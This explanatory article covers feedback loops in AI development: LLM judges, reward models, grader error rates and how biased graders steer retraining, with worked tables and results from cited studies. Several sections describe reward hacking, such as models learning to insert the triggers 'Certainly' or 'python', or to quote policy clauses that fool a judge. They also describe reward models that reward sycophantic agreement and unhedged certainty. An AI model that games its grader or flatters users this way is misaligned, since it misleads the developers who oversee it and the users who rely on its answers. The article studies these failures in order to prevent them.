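# Feedback loops in AI development: when automated evaluation speeds improvement and when a biased judge entrenches its errors

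## What an evaluation loop is

An evaluation loop is a cycle in which scores on an AI system's outputs determine how the system changes next. Developers use such loops to improve chatbots, coding agents and the language models underneath them. The *generator* produces the outputs, and the *grader* turns each output into a score or a verdict. The grader can be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a record of what users did next, or an *LLM judge*, which is a second large language model instructed to score or compare outputs. An LLM judge needs no expert's time, so a loop that relies on it can run far faster than one that waits for human raters.

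Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that "better" inside a loop means only better according to the grader. The drawback of the loop's speed is that it also optimizes for whatever the grader gets wrong.

### The four steps of a cycle

Take a retailer with an assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can return an opened printer after three weeks. The assistant looks up passages in the company's returns policy and help pages and writes an answer from them. One cycle of an evaluation loop for this assistant has four steps:

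1. *Generate.* The assistant answers a batch of 100 customer questions.
2. *Grade.* An LLM judge reads each question, the retrieved passages and the answer. Its instructions tell it to pass an answer that is correct and that the passages support, and to fail any other.
3. *Change.* A developer, or another program, uses the verdicts to alter the assistant.
4. *Redeploy.* The altered assistant replaces the old one and answers the next customers, whose questions make up the next batch.

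The new version writes the answers that the judge grades next, so every cycle starts from what the last one left behind.

OpenAI's tutorial *Self-Evolving Agents* describes such a loop for an agent that summarises about 70 sections of a drug-manufacturing document. One program checks that the summary keeps the chemical names, another checks its length, a third measures its similarity to the source text, and an LLM judge scores its accuracy. The loop generates new prompts until the combined score passes a threshold (0.8 in the example) or the retries run out (after ten, say), in which case engineers get an alert. A prompt that passes the threshold becomes the baseline for the next round.

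OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, which OpenAI's *Evals* index dates to May 2026, comes closer to the retailer's case. Its agent answers questions about a fictional company from the company's own files, some of which conflict. The board presentation lists annual recurring revenue of $43.0 million, while the finance team's controlled figures show $36.9 million. A grader therefore has to catch fluent answers that cite the wrong file. Comments from people and from a model on five recorded runs become reusable tests, and a coding agent receives a ranked list of changes to make. The run takes about 20 minutes. The developer decides whether a person approves each change or the pipeline merges and deploys it automatically.

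Companies have built loops of this kind around real assistants too. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which people grade responses during live conversations. They record which response they prefer, why they adopted it and what knowledge was missing, and their annotations go into the training data. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes NVInfo AI, a retrieval assistant that logs feedback from its users. An LLM judge had rated the assistant's correctness at 4.2 out of 5 before the improvement loop began.

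### Four routes from score to change

The least resource-intensive way to improve an assistant is to edit its instructions or the program around it, leaving the model itself unchanged. A person or an optimiser (usually another language model) makes the edit, and the judge scores the old and new versions on the same questions, called the *selection set*. The loop keeps the version that scores better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops that rewrite prompts for contract review and similar work, describes a rule that keeps an edit only if the pass rate afterwards is at least as high as before.

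Retraining a model on outputs that passed changes its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The model writes several answers to each question, and the developer discards those that failed and trains the model to imitate the rest. If the judge passes a bad answer, the model is trained to imitate that too.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgment of which answer in each pair is better. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model learns whatever consistently separates preferred answers from rejected ones, including features that should not have counted, such as length.

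Reinforcement learning feeds the score into the update directly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one step of a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, the grader gives answer *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm turns that reward into an "advantage":

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

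The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The update then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose six of eight answers pass and get reward 1, while two fail and get reward 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of roughly +0.58 and each fail −1.73. A bad answer that passes gets the same +0.58 as a good one. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

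### Verdict against truth

To see how far off the judge is, the retailer needs to know which answers are actually good. Suppose an expert rereads the 100 answers and finds 70 good and 30 bad. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge passes | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The *false-pass rate* is the share of truly bad answers that the judge passes, here 9 of 30, or 30%. The *false-fail rate* is the share of truly good answers that it fails, here 7 of 70, or 10%. Research papers usually call these the false-positive and false-negative rates. Both differ from the share of passed answers that are bad, which is 9 of 72, or 12.5%. If the retailer retrained on every passed answer, 12.5% of the training examples would be bad.

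Error rates of this size do occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on mathematics problems in which an LLM grader passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones.

The table doesn't show which bad answers got through, which matters a great deal in a loop. *Noise* is grading error with no consistent direction, so over many answers it averages out and favors no kind of bad answer over another. *Bias* leans the same way each time, and grading more answers does not remove it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction precisely. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is truly right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format.

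The retailer's judge could produce the same table whether it is noisy or biased. A noisy judge would pass each bad answer with 30% probability, regardless of its content. A biased judge might pass every bad answer that quotes a clause from the company's policy, relevant or not, and fail all the others. If nine of the 30 bad answers quote a clause, the counts would be the same.

### A wrong number and a wrong direction

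Either judge does little harm when it is used once, to report how good the assistant is. It gives a pass rate of 72% when the true rate is 70%, because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel. A manager who knows the two error rates can correct the figure.

The two cases differ once the same judge has to choose between versions in a loop. Suppose the optimiser proposes two edits. One fixes ten of the bad answers that the judge failed. The other tells the assistant to quote a policy clause in every answer, which improves none of them. Assume that quoting doesn't change how the judge treats good answers.

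| Edit | Truly good answers | Expected passes, noisy judge | Expected passes, biased judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Repair ten bad answers | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Always quote a clause | 70 | 72 | 93 |

The noisy judge shows a six-point improvement when the real one is ten, but it ranks the edits correctly, though luck could still reverse the order on a single batch. The biased judge scores the useless edit twelve points above the useful one, so a loop that keeps the higher-scoring edit keeps the useless one. The next cycle then starts from a worse position than the scores indicate. The biased judge fails only seven answers, all of them good, and passes 30 bad ones. A developer who reads the failures to plan the next edit would be looking for faults in correct answers.

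Wahi draws the same contrast from experience. A biased evaluator used once gives a wrong score, but a loop that optimises against it changes the system in the wrong direction. Raising the grader's score without improving the work is called *reward hacking*. The model does not have to intend it. In the retailer's case, the optimiser only had to favour answers that passed.

In controlled experiments, Egashira and colleagues trained small language models by reinforcement learning on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Sums have exact answers, so the researchers could plant errors in an otherwise perfect grader and track true accuracy throughout. Moderate random errors slowed learning, but final accuracy was mostly close to that of a run with an error-free grader. Planted bias had a different effect. In one run the grader passed any output containing the word "Certainly", and in another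 it passed any output containing "python".

Gupta and Joshi report resulting accuracies of 85.6% with the clean grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. Models trained with the "Certainly" error opened with that word and then gave mostly sound working, whereas those trained with the "python" error tended to write code-like text and then state an arbitrary number as its output. Collapse could follow even when the grader passed very few wrong answers at the outset, so the starting error rate gave little warning.

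These are toy tasks with deliberately crude errors, and an LLM judge's weaknesses can rarely be reduced to a single keyword. Still, Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies in the wider literature. They find that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their evidence is narrow, since most of the tasks are mathematical and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

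In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, which assumes purely random errors, training makes the model worse once the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates add up to more than 1. The rates for the retailer's judge, 0.3 and 0.1, add up to 0.4, well below that limit.

### A short history

People supplied the first labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues applied to large language models in 2022, raters compare outputs, and developers train a reward model on the raters' choices, then train the language model against the reward model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) says developers looked for a substitute because expert labels are scarce and expensive, and because human feedback may carry less information about how to improve models further as they approach human ability in a field.

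Soon afterwards, Bai and colleagues (2022) and Lee and colleagues (2023) used language models to supply preference labels that people would otherwise have given. The rest of the loop could stay the same.

A separate line of work had models learn from their own output. In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning, keeps the reasoning that reached a correct answer according to an external answer key, trains on it and repeats. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) removed the external key and had one model both write the responses and judge them, so the generator and grader change together. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted case of a truly recursive training loop. They also trace a characteristic failure to the design, because a generator and a grader that share weights tend to share mistakes.

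The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly edit the instructions, tools and code around a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that have modified themselves and tests each modification on programming benchmarks. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) proposes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Its results include faster matrix-multiplication routines for Google's own AI infrastructure. The later Red Queen Gödel Machine drops the fixed benchmark and lets the graders evolve alongside the agents.

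In the core of Chen and colleagues' sample, the number of papers per quarter rose from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. In nearly all the work they survey, people still audit the results and decide what to deploy.

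## Deciding whether a loop can improve the model

A loop can improve a model only if the grader supplies information that the generator lacks. The generator already writes both good and bad answers but can't reliably tell them apart, so the grader's verdicts are useful only to the extent that they separate good answers from bad ones. A grader that passed 72% of the retailer's answers at random would produce a training set in which about 70% of the answers were good, the same share as before grading.

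The information needed to improve the model can come from outside, for example from software tests, an expert's answer key or a stronger model. It can also come from the model itself, if the model is better at checking answers than at writing them.

### Measuring what the grader adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity that a developer can measure. They compare the average quality of a generator's answers with the average quality after a grader has filtered them, and call the difference the *generation-verification gap*:

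gap = quality of the filtered answers − quality of all the answers

In the retailer's table, 70% of all answers are good, compared with 87.5% (63 of 72) of those the judge passes. Retraining on the answers that passed should gain at least the 17.5-point difference, minus whatever the model fails to learn from them.

The 17.5 points may overstate the judge's ability, however. Song and colleagues apply the filter separately to each question, so the grader has to choose among several answers to the same question. The retailer has only one answer per question, so its judge could have reached 87.5% by passing the answers to easy questions and failing the answers to hard ones, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. To measure the gap fairly, the developer would need to collect several answers to each question, have an expert label them all, and compare the answers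 the judge picks with the average. If the assistant gives the same answer every time, the gap is zero however good the judge is, because the judge has nothing to choose between.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this difference in difficulty a computational gap. They also describe a factual gap, since recognising a name is easier than recalling it. A language model can check a fact with one yes-or-no decision, but to state the fact it has to get a whole sequence of words right. There is also an aesthetic gap, since a reader can recognise fine prose without being able to write it. This gap is hard to measure because there is no agreed right answer.

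Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by training eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that no model could have seen them before. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and the gap tended to close with further training. A model that checks its own factual answers can therefore gain the most on facts it has learned to verify but cannot yet produce.

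In a further experiment, the researchers changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version alone. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. This matters for assistants that work from company documents. If the retailer cut its returns window from 30 days to 14, a judge working from memory might accept either figure. A judge that reads the current policy alongside the answer depends less on its memory.

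*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler check, in which the model answers a question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer will usually be the right one, given enough attempts. On three test datasets, the most common answer was correct more often than a single attempt, so the model could learn from it. When the most common answer is wrong, though, training on it reinforces the mistake.

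### How far a model can improve on its own verdicts

Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of math problems, sampling 128 answers per problem. The gap was zero or negative for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B under nearly every checking method, even though these models could solve some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring. With some checking methods, the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with training compute.

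When one model graded another's answers, the gap was larger with a more able grader and smaller with a more able generator. The gap fell to zero within a handful of rounds of self-improvement, and the answers became less varied. How quickly it closed did not depend on the model's capacity. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which self-improvement starts may well have changed.

Later evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with one billion parameters often revised correct solutions into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training with true answers. A four-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but its feedback to itself was not good enough for it to progress to puzzles with six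 to eight. The paper also cites work that found gains in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the size needed may depend on the task and the model family.

Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without external feedback and sometimes get worse when they try. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model to produce answers doesn't correspondingly improve its ability to check them, although training it to check does improve its answers. A developer who trains only the generator therefore can't count on the judge improving too, even when one model does both jobs.

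### When the judge has to solve the task itself

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) question whether checking is easier than answering when the judge has no reference answer. In their model, the judge works out its own answer and passes the candidate if the two agree. A right candidate therefore passes with probability *c*, the probability that the judge's own answer is right. A wrong candidate passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If there are *k* possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, the probability of this is (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

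They measure the judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5. Under these assumptions:

AUC = ½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1))

The judge's AUC exceeds one half only if *c* > 1/*k*, meaning that the judge solves the task more often than it would by guessing. A judge that solves 26.7% of five-option questions would reach an AUC of only 0.542.

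A second version drops the assumption that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly. If ρ is the probability that the judge repeats the generator's mistake when the generator is wrong, the AUC is ½(1 + *c* − ρ). A judge no better at the task than the generator can therefore still add information if it makes different mistakes, but it adds none if it repeats the generator's mistakes as often as it finds the right answer.

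To test the model, Chen, Wei and colleagues attached a Claude Sonnet judge to a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, and recorded the judge's scores without using them in any decision. The AUC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was 0.489 on research mathematics, about what guessing would give, and 0.735 on factual questions. Pooling answers across all the factual questions would have given 0.855, because easy questions get both more right answers and higher scores.

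The observed AUC stayed below the predicted ceiling in four of the five combinations of judge and task. The exception was a Claude Haiku judge on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where only the pooled figure was available.

A published benchmark score is a poor guide to *c*. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% when the researchers counted only the questions it finished, and 62.6% when they counted unfinished attempts as failures. On a newer set of questions in the same subjects, which was less likely to be in its training data, its accuracy was 54.7%.

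In a small trial, judges then decided which edits to keep. On mathematics, the agent finished with 23.8% accuracy under a judge that had failed the AUC test, compared with 35.0% when edits were accepted at random. On factual questions, a judge that had passed the test accepted no harmful edits but rejected many useful ones. The agent finished at 82.5%, compared with 87.5% under random acceptance and 90.8% under a grader with the true answers. These figures are rough because each condition had only two or three runs, but passing the test did not guarantee a better agent.

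Chen, Wei and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. A judge that can check the units of a result, or one step of a proof, doesn't need to solve the whole problem. Their claim therefore conflicts less than it appears to with work on the generation-verification gap, because checking becomes easier when there is something to check against. The retailer's judge, for example, is given the policy passages, so it doesn't need to know the returns policy already as long as it reads them correctly.

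### How good the grader has to be

*Model collapse* is the decline in a model's quality when it trains on data that other models produced. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (*Beyond Model Collapse*, 2024) studied how much grading it takes to prevent this, using a task whose answers a computer can check exactly. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space), and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true value.

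The model often produced a correct answer but failed to rank it first. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time, compared with 20.2% for its standard answer.

The researchers then had this model generate up to 10 million new examples and trained fresh models on them under three kinds of grading:

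- With no grading, the new model did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data as the generator had learned from.
- A perfect grader, which kept only correct answers, nearly doubled accuracy.
- Noisy graders kept every correct answer and also let through a fixed share of the wrong ones, chosen at random. Accuracy rose as that share fell.

To compare graders, Feng and colleagues use a quantity called *p*\*:

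*p*\* = 1 / (1 + share of bad answers kept / share of good answers kept)

*p*\* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for no grading. With 10 million examples, the new model began to outperform the generator at a *p*\* of about 0.65. A grader could therefore let through roughly 54% of the wrong answers and still be worth using, although how much harm each one does depends on the task and the training method.

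The theory behind *p*\* covers a simple yes-or-no classifier with unlimited training data. In that setting, the retrained classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below *p*\* and learns the opposite of the truth if the rate is above it. Feng and colleagues describe the observed 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, but the generator's standard accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.8, so the match is loose.

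A second experiment used news summaries, which can't be marked simply right or wrong. The generator, a Llama-2 model trained on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, summarised every article in the dataset. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries closest to the human versions beat one trained on all the human summaries. Llama-3 writes better summaries than the generator, but training on the summaries it selected worked only about as well as training on a random selection. Training on the summaries Llama-2 itself was most confident in did produce a model better than the generator.

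Feng and colleagues attribute that last gain to the articles. Selecting from the full dataset brought in articles the generator had not trained on, and favoured ones that were easy to learn from. A loop can therefore improve a model through new questions as well as through the grader's verdicts, and a developer who adds both at once cannot tell which helped.

### Where repeated retraining ends

In the eigenvalue experiment the grader's errors were random. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, gave the grader a consistent lean and worked out where repeated cycles lead. Their setting is linear regression, in which an output *y* depends on inputs *x* through a list of unknown coefficients:

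*y* = *x* · θ<sub>true</sub> + random noise

The generator starts with an estimate, θ<sub>0</sub>, fitted to a limited set of real observations. The grader doesn't know the true coefficients either. It has a centre of belief, θ<sub>grader</sub>, and a radius *r* around that centre within which it takes the truth to lie. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. The generator produces new pairs of *x* and *y* from its current estimate, with fresh noise added.
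2. The grader accepts a pair if |*y* − *x* · θ<sub>grader</sub>| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ<sub>c</sub>. Here ‖*x*‖ is the size of the input and σ<sub>c</sub> is an allowance for noise. In other words, *y* has to lie close enough to what the grader would have expected.
3. The generator fits a new estimate to the accepted pairs alone and discards all earlier data.

The distance between θ<sub>grader</sub> and θ<sub>true</sub> is the grader's bias. The radius sets its selectivity, so a smaller *r* means a stricter grader.

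One cycle trades variance for bias. The first estimate is off partly by luck, because another set of real observations would have given another estimate. The grader rejects outputs far from its own centre, which pulls the next estimate inwards and removes some of that luck. If the centre is in the wrong place, the same pull adds a consistent error. For each independent direction in the data, measured in units of the noise variance, the expected squared error is:

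before: 1/μ²

after: *m*<sub>1</sub>² + (*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>3</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>²)/μ² + *m*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>, plus small corrections

The quantity μ² grows with the amount of real data, and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of accepted synthetic examples. The factor *m*<sub>2</sub> is between 0 and 1, and it is smaller when the filter narrows the spread of outputs more. Both *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>3</sub> come from the grader's bias and are zero if it has none. With an unbiased grader, an *m*<sub>2</sub> of 0.5 and plenty of synthetic data, one cycle cuts the squared error to a quarter. With a biased grader, the *m*<sub>1</sub>² term remains however many examples the generator produces. A generator that started with very little real data can still improve, because its variance was high and reducing it can outweigh the error the bias adds.

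As the cycle repeats, the influence of the original data fades. Yi and colleagues prove that after *k* cycles the expected squared distance from the estimate to θ<sub>grader</sub>, the grader's centre of belief, is at most ρ<sup>2*k*</sup> times the starting squared distance, plus a sampling term. The constant ρ is below 1, and a larger ρ means slower convergence. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling term shrinks to zero and the estimate converges to θ<sub>grader</sub>, wherever the truth lies.

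Selectivity changes ρ, and therefore how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. In a 60-cycle simulation with a biased grader, the estimate reached the same wrong value sooner when the filter was stricter. Over many cycles, the loop therefore improves the generator only if the grader's centre is closer to the truth than the generator's first estimate was.

### A test on images

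Yi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of about 60,000. The grader was a separate network trained on the whole collection to tell real digits from generated ones. In each cycle, they kept the 10% of new images of each digit that the grader rated most realistic and retrained the model on those.

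The images improved rapidly for about 15 cycles and then levelled off. After 40 cycles, the best run scored 21.17 on Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). A model trained on all the real images scored 17.56. Without a grader, quality fell sharply.

When the researchers initially trained the generator on all 60,000 images, the same grader prevented collapse but produced no improvement, because the generator had already learned everything the grader could provide.

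A second measure, the negative evidence lower bound, reflects how well a model accounts for real test images, and again lower is better. It improved for the first 10 to 15 cycles and then worsened, ending at about 111 after 50 cycles, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. Adding more synthetic images per cycle sped up the early gains but led to nearly the same final value. The grader rewarded realistic-looking digits and tended to reject unusual ones, so the images kept getting sharper while the second measure worsened, a loss that a developer tracking only sharpness would have missed.

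### A toy example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the retailer's assistant also estimates how long repairs take, and its estimates are 10 days too short on average, an error of −10. The grader favours estimates that are 3 days too long, so its bias is +3. Each cycle closes 30% of the distance between the assistant and the grader:

new error = old error + 0.3 × (3 − old error)

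The last column repeats the calculation for a stricter grader that closes 60% of the distance each time.

| Cycle | Error, closing 30% | Error, closing 60% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 1 | −6.1 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −3.4 | +0.9 |
| 3 | −1.5 | +2.2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| 5 | +0.8 | +2.9 |
| Eventually | +3.0 | +3.0 |

With the first grader, the estimates improve for four cycles until they almost exactly match the truth, then overshoot it and get worse. With the stricter grader, they are most accurate in the second cycle. In both cases the assistant moves closer to what the grader rewards in every cycle, so its scores keep rising after the estimates start getting worse.

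The final error of 3 days is still much smaller than the original 10, but an assistant that started only 2 days short would end up worse than it began. If the grader instead favoured estimates 3 days too short, the assistant that started 10 days short would improve throughout and level off at 3 days short. Whether accuracy peaks and then declines or only levels off depends on which side of the truth the grader's preferred estimate lies.

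### What the linear theory leaves open

Yi and colleagues have not proved convergence for large language models, and they leave both richer models and the behaviour of LLM graders to future work. Their grader has one fixed centre and applies one fixed rule, whereas an LLM judge may be biased in one direction on refunds and in another on repairs. If the judge shares weights with the generator, its centre may also move as the generator learns. The proof assumes retraining on synthetic data alone, so it does not cover loops that keep adding fresh human examples or loops that edit a prompt and leave the weights unchanged. It also does not give the number of cycles to run, because that depends on where the generator and the grader are relative to the unknown truth.

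The theorem also depends on a grader that rejects estimates that are too high as well as those that are too low. In an appendix, Yi and colleagues analyse a grader that sets only an upper or only a lower limit, and find that the estimate never settles. For example, a grader that rejected repair estimates only for being too long would push the assistant towards ever shorter ones.

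## Choosing a grader and measuring its errors

A feedback loop moves a system towards whatever its grader rewards, so a developer needs to know what kinds of errors the grader makes before connecting it. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because two graders can each agree with experts on 85% of answers while one accepts bad answers and the other rejects good ones.

### What each kind of grader can detect

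An *executable check* is a program that tests an output against a fixed rule. The retailer could write one to confirm that every policy clause an answer cites exists. The check runs in a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, but it detects only the errors its author anticipated. It would pass an answer that cites the right clause but contradicts it. A rule that is too narrow can also fail a correct answer, such as one that says "two weeks" when the rule looks for "14 days".

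*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, measured how much rule-based checks miss by planting one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. Sixty of the defects were a changed digit in an intermediate value, and the other 60 were a misstated rule or formula with no digits changed. The rule-based checks missed all 60 of the misstated rules and formulas. Four LLM judges did better, but none labelled more than about a third of them as errors.

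An LLM judge can read the returns policy alongside the answer, so it can catch a contradiction that no one wrote a rule for. Its task is easier if it also has the correct answer, because it then only has to compare the two answers, as *Competence, Not Accuracy* notes. Its performance also depends heavily on the model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, and scored them with Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three Anthropic models averaged 0.770 and three OpenAI flagship models averaged 0.467.

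LLM judges are attractive because they are much cheaper than human annotators. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 responses, or about two cents per score. They estimate that three human annotators per response, at $25 an hour, would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or roughly a dollar per label.

A reward model also takes little compute to run, but someone has to collect preference labels and train it first. It outputs only a number, so a developer can't read why it gave that score.

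User behaviour costs nothing extra to collect and comes from the people the assistant is meant to serve, but customers can judge only what they notice. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can return her opened printer, she may click the thumbs-up and learn a week later that the shop won't take it. Another customer may click the thumbs-down because the assistant correctly told her no.

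| Grader | What it can detect | Cost | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | Whatever its author wrote as a rule | Programming time, then almost nothing | Passes any mistake outside the rules |
| Reward model | Features that separated preferred from rejected answers in training | Preference labels and training, then little | Rewards or penalises style, confidence and agreement with the user |
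| LLM judge | Meaning, if it has the evidence and can follow it | A few cents per output | Often passes fluent mistakes, though strict instructions can reverse this |
| User behaviour | What users notice and care about | Nothing extra, but the signal may arrive late | Passes welcome mistakes and fails unwelcome truths |

### Lenient judges and strict ones

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested LLM judges on feedback that other models had written about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges rejected less than 4% of the valid feedback (false fails) but accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback (false passes).

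An accuracy figure can easily hide leniency of this kind. If 90% of a retailer's answers were good, a judge that recognised 96% of good answers and caught 25% of bad ones would agree with the experts about 89% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out customer transactions, similarly criticises most earlier research for testing whether a judge ranks outputs as a person would, which doesn't show what the judge misses.

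Other judges tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with access to the official answers graded answers to legal questions, and two people rated the same answers. Per 100 answers, the people rated 72 correct and 28 incorrect. The judge failed 10.8 of the 72, a false-fail rate of 15%, and passed only 0.9 of the 28, a false-pass rate of about 3%. It tended to fail answers that were right but less specific than the official one.

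Models can err in different directions when judging the same task. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked several models to judge whether responses respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while another judge did the reverse. Fanar's ratio of misses to false flags was at least fourteen to one until the prompt included worked examples. One model's safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the bad responses. A feedback loop that drops unjudged responses, or counts them as passes, loses the cases it most needs.

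Worked examples can also make a judge lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of accepted answers among the examples in a judge's prompt, using two datasets of questions about videos. When most examples were accepted answers, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset and 83.0% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 points more than human raters did. On the second dataset, it gave about 52 false passes and 13 false fails in 200 answers. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human raters' rate. A developer who illustrates a rubric mainly with good answers may therefore make the judge lenient without meaning to.

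### Length, position and tone

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases of LLM judges: they favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers. The position bias seems to have largely disappeared, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found it in none of the five 2026 LLM judges it tested.

The evidence on length is less consistent. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a length bias in all five of those judges, but *Reliability without Validity* found a bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges and concluded that the problem had shrunk substantially. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with extra text, three judges preferred the padded versions (+0.24 to +0.44), a Claude judge preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o showed almost no preference (−0.04). All five usually preferred the longer answer when it was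 more complete.

These studies measure length bias in different ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Even the direction of the bias varies between models, so a developer can't rely on a published correction and has to test the judge that the loop will use.

An answer's tone can sway judges too. When *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* changed the sentiment of answers, some rewrites reversed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others reversed almost none. A panel of judges would have given little protection against the first kind of rewrite, because its members would have made the same error.

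### Biases in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. To measure length bias, they checked how often each model scored a correct answer to a school-level maths problem higher than an incorrect one. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words. The correct answers came in an ordinary version of 171 words and a padded version of 477.

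An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both versions. The oldest of the five did little better than chance on ordinary answers but often picked the correct answer when it was padded, which suggests that it mainly rewarded length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues find that such efforts can overcorrect.

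The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Training on these scores in a loop would push an assistant towards sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues took only questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. With the suggestion added, the reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. In the retailer's case, a customer might write "I think I have 60 days", and the grader might reward the assistant for agreeing.

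In all five, accuracy shifted by 2% to 28% depending on the correct option's position in a list. The scores also varied with how typical a text was of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. A model whose style the grader scores higher could therefore gain some reward without writing better answers.

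Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a generator against the biased scores, so their results show which errors a feedback loop could exploit, but not how much it would exploit them.

### Preference for a model's own outputs

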